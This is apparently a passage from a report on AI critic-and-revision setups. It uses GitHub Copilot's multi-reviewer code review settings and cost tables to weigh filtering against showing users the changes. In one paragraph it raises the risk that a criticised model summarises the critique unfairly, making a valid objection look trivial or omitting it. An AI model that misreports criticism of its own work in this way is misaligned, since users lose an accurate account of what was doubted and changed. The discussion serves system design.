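Showing only a revised answer saves users the work of checking objections, which can take far longer than producing them. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, mentions a study by the security company Forescout that tested 312 possible vulnerabilities in networking software and confirmed 99. The automated analysis took about 10 hours. Validation took about 80 more, or roughly 15 minutes per possible vulnerability. Most objections to ordinary answers are quicker to check, but users would probably soon stop reading them if they came with every answer.

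A system can reduce this work without hiding the whole critique. GitHub's Copilot code review filters its comments before showing them to developers. In its Balanced setting, three AI reviewers read a change and a fourth checks their findings. In one example, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. The checking reviewer could open another file and see that the app already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. In GitHub's tests, Balanced left just over one finding per review on average, and 75% of its comments pointed to real issues.

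Filtering can remove good objections too. The cheaper Lite setting publishes a comment only if enough of its four reviewers report the same issue, so the developer may never see a bug that only one of them notices. Revision has the same weakness, because the answering model can reject a correct objection. If it keeps 1952, a user who sees only the final answer won't know that another model gave a different date.

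A possible compromise is to show users what changed. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that Copilot gives the user a summary of the critique, such as a note that it updated its plan because of a blind spot the critic had found. The summary is quick to read and warns the user that part of the plan was doubtful. But the main model writes it, so the user depends on the criticised model to report the criticism fairly. If the main model misinterpreted an objection, the summary might make it look trivial or leave it out.

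For factual answers, a better note would list each changed claim with its old and new wording and a quotation from a source, much like the evidence-only display in the fact-checking experiment. A user could then confirm the change from 1952 to 1956 in a few seconds without reading the critic's argument about locks. The note should also list objections that the answering model rejected but that would make a serious difference.

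### What a cheap critic saves

A cheap critic saves much less money when the strong model has to revise every answer. The next table uses the prices listed earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It assumes 500 tokens for a question, 2,000 for Astra's answer, 1,000 for a critique and 2,000 for a revised answer, including any reasoning.

| Arrangement | Cost per answer |
|---|---|
| Astra answers | 8.4 cents |
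| Sol criticises, user reads the critique | 9.9 cents |
| Sol criticises, Astra revises only flagged answers | 11.1 cents |
| Astra criticises, user reads the critique | 14.4 cents |
| Astra rereads and revises every answer, with no separate critique | 18.4 cents |
| Sol criticises, Astra revises every answer | 20.7 cents |
| Astra criticises and revises every answer | 25.2 cents |

The third row assumes that the critic flags 11.5% of answers, as the hypothetical critic does. A critique from Sol costs a quarter as much as one from Astra, but if Astra revises every answer, using Sol as the critic cuts the total cost by only about 18%. Having Astra reread and revise its own answer in one step costs even less. To justify the extra cost, Sol would have to find errors that Astra misses on a second reading, and Jin and colleagues' experiment lacks the comparison needed to show whether a weak critic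 can.

Revising only the flagged answers keeps most of the saving. It also prevents the strong model from introducing errors into correct answers that the critic didn't flag.

GitHub's code review gives actual costs for cheap and expensive checking. Max uses eight reviewers across three models, plus another that checks and combines their findings.

| Setting | Median cost per review | Median time | Issues caught |
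|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.19 | about 4 minutes | 57% |
| Balanced | $1.18 | about 4 minutes | 61% |
| Max | $7.90 | 12 minutes | 67% |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches 10 percentage points more of the issues. That would be poor value for most changes, but the extra cost could be justified for code that controls who can log in. The comparison is rough, because GitHub estimated the detection rates itself and tested Max only on changes at GitHub and Microsoft.

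If a user pays for a second review, using a different model may be better value than running the same one again. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in GitHub's benchmark of 219 proposed changes. The best setup using only one of them caught 61.3%.

In November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced a setting called Adaptive, still in public preview, which chooses Lite, Balanced or Max according to how complex and risky a change is. At the median prices, sending one change in ten to Max and the rest to Lite would cost about $0.96 per review, less than using Balanced for everything. The true cost would probably be higher, since the changes sent to Max are likely to be long and complicated.

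Adaptive can give a risky change a thorough review without a cheap critic first finding a problem. A system for checking ordinary answers could likewise send every answer about a medicine dose to a stronger checker, and use the cheap critic to choose which other answers to send.
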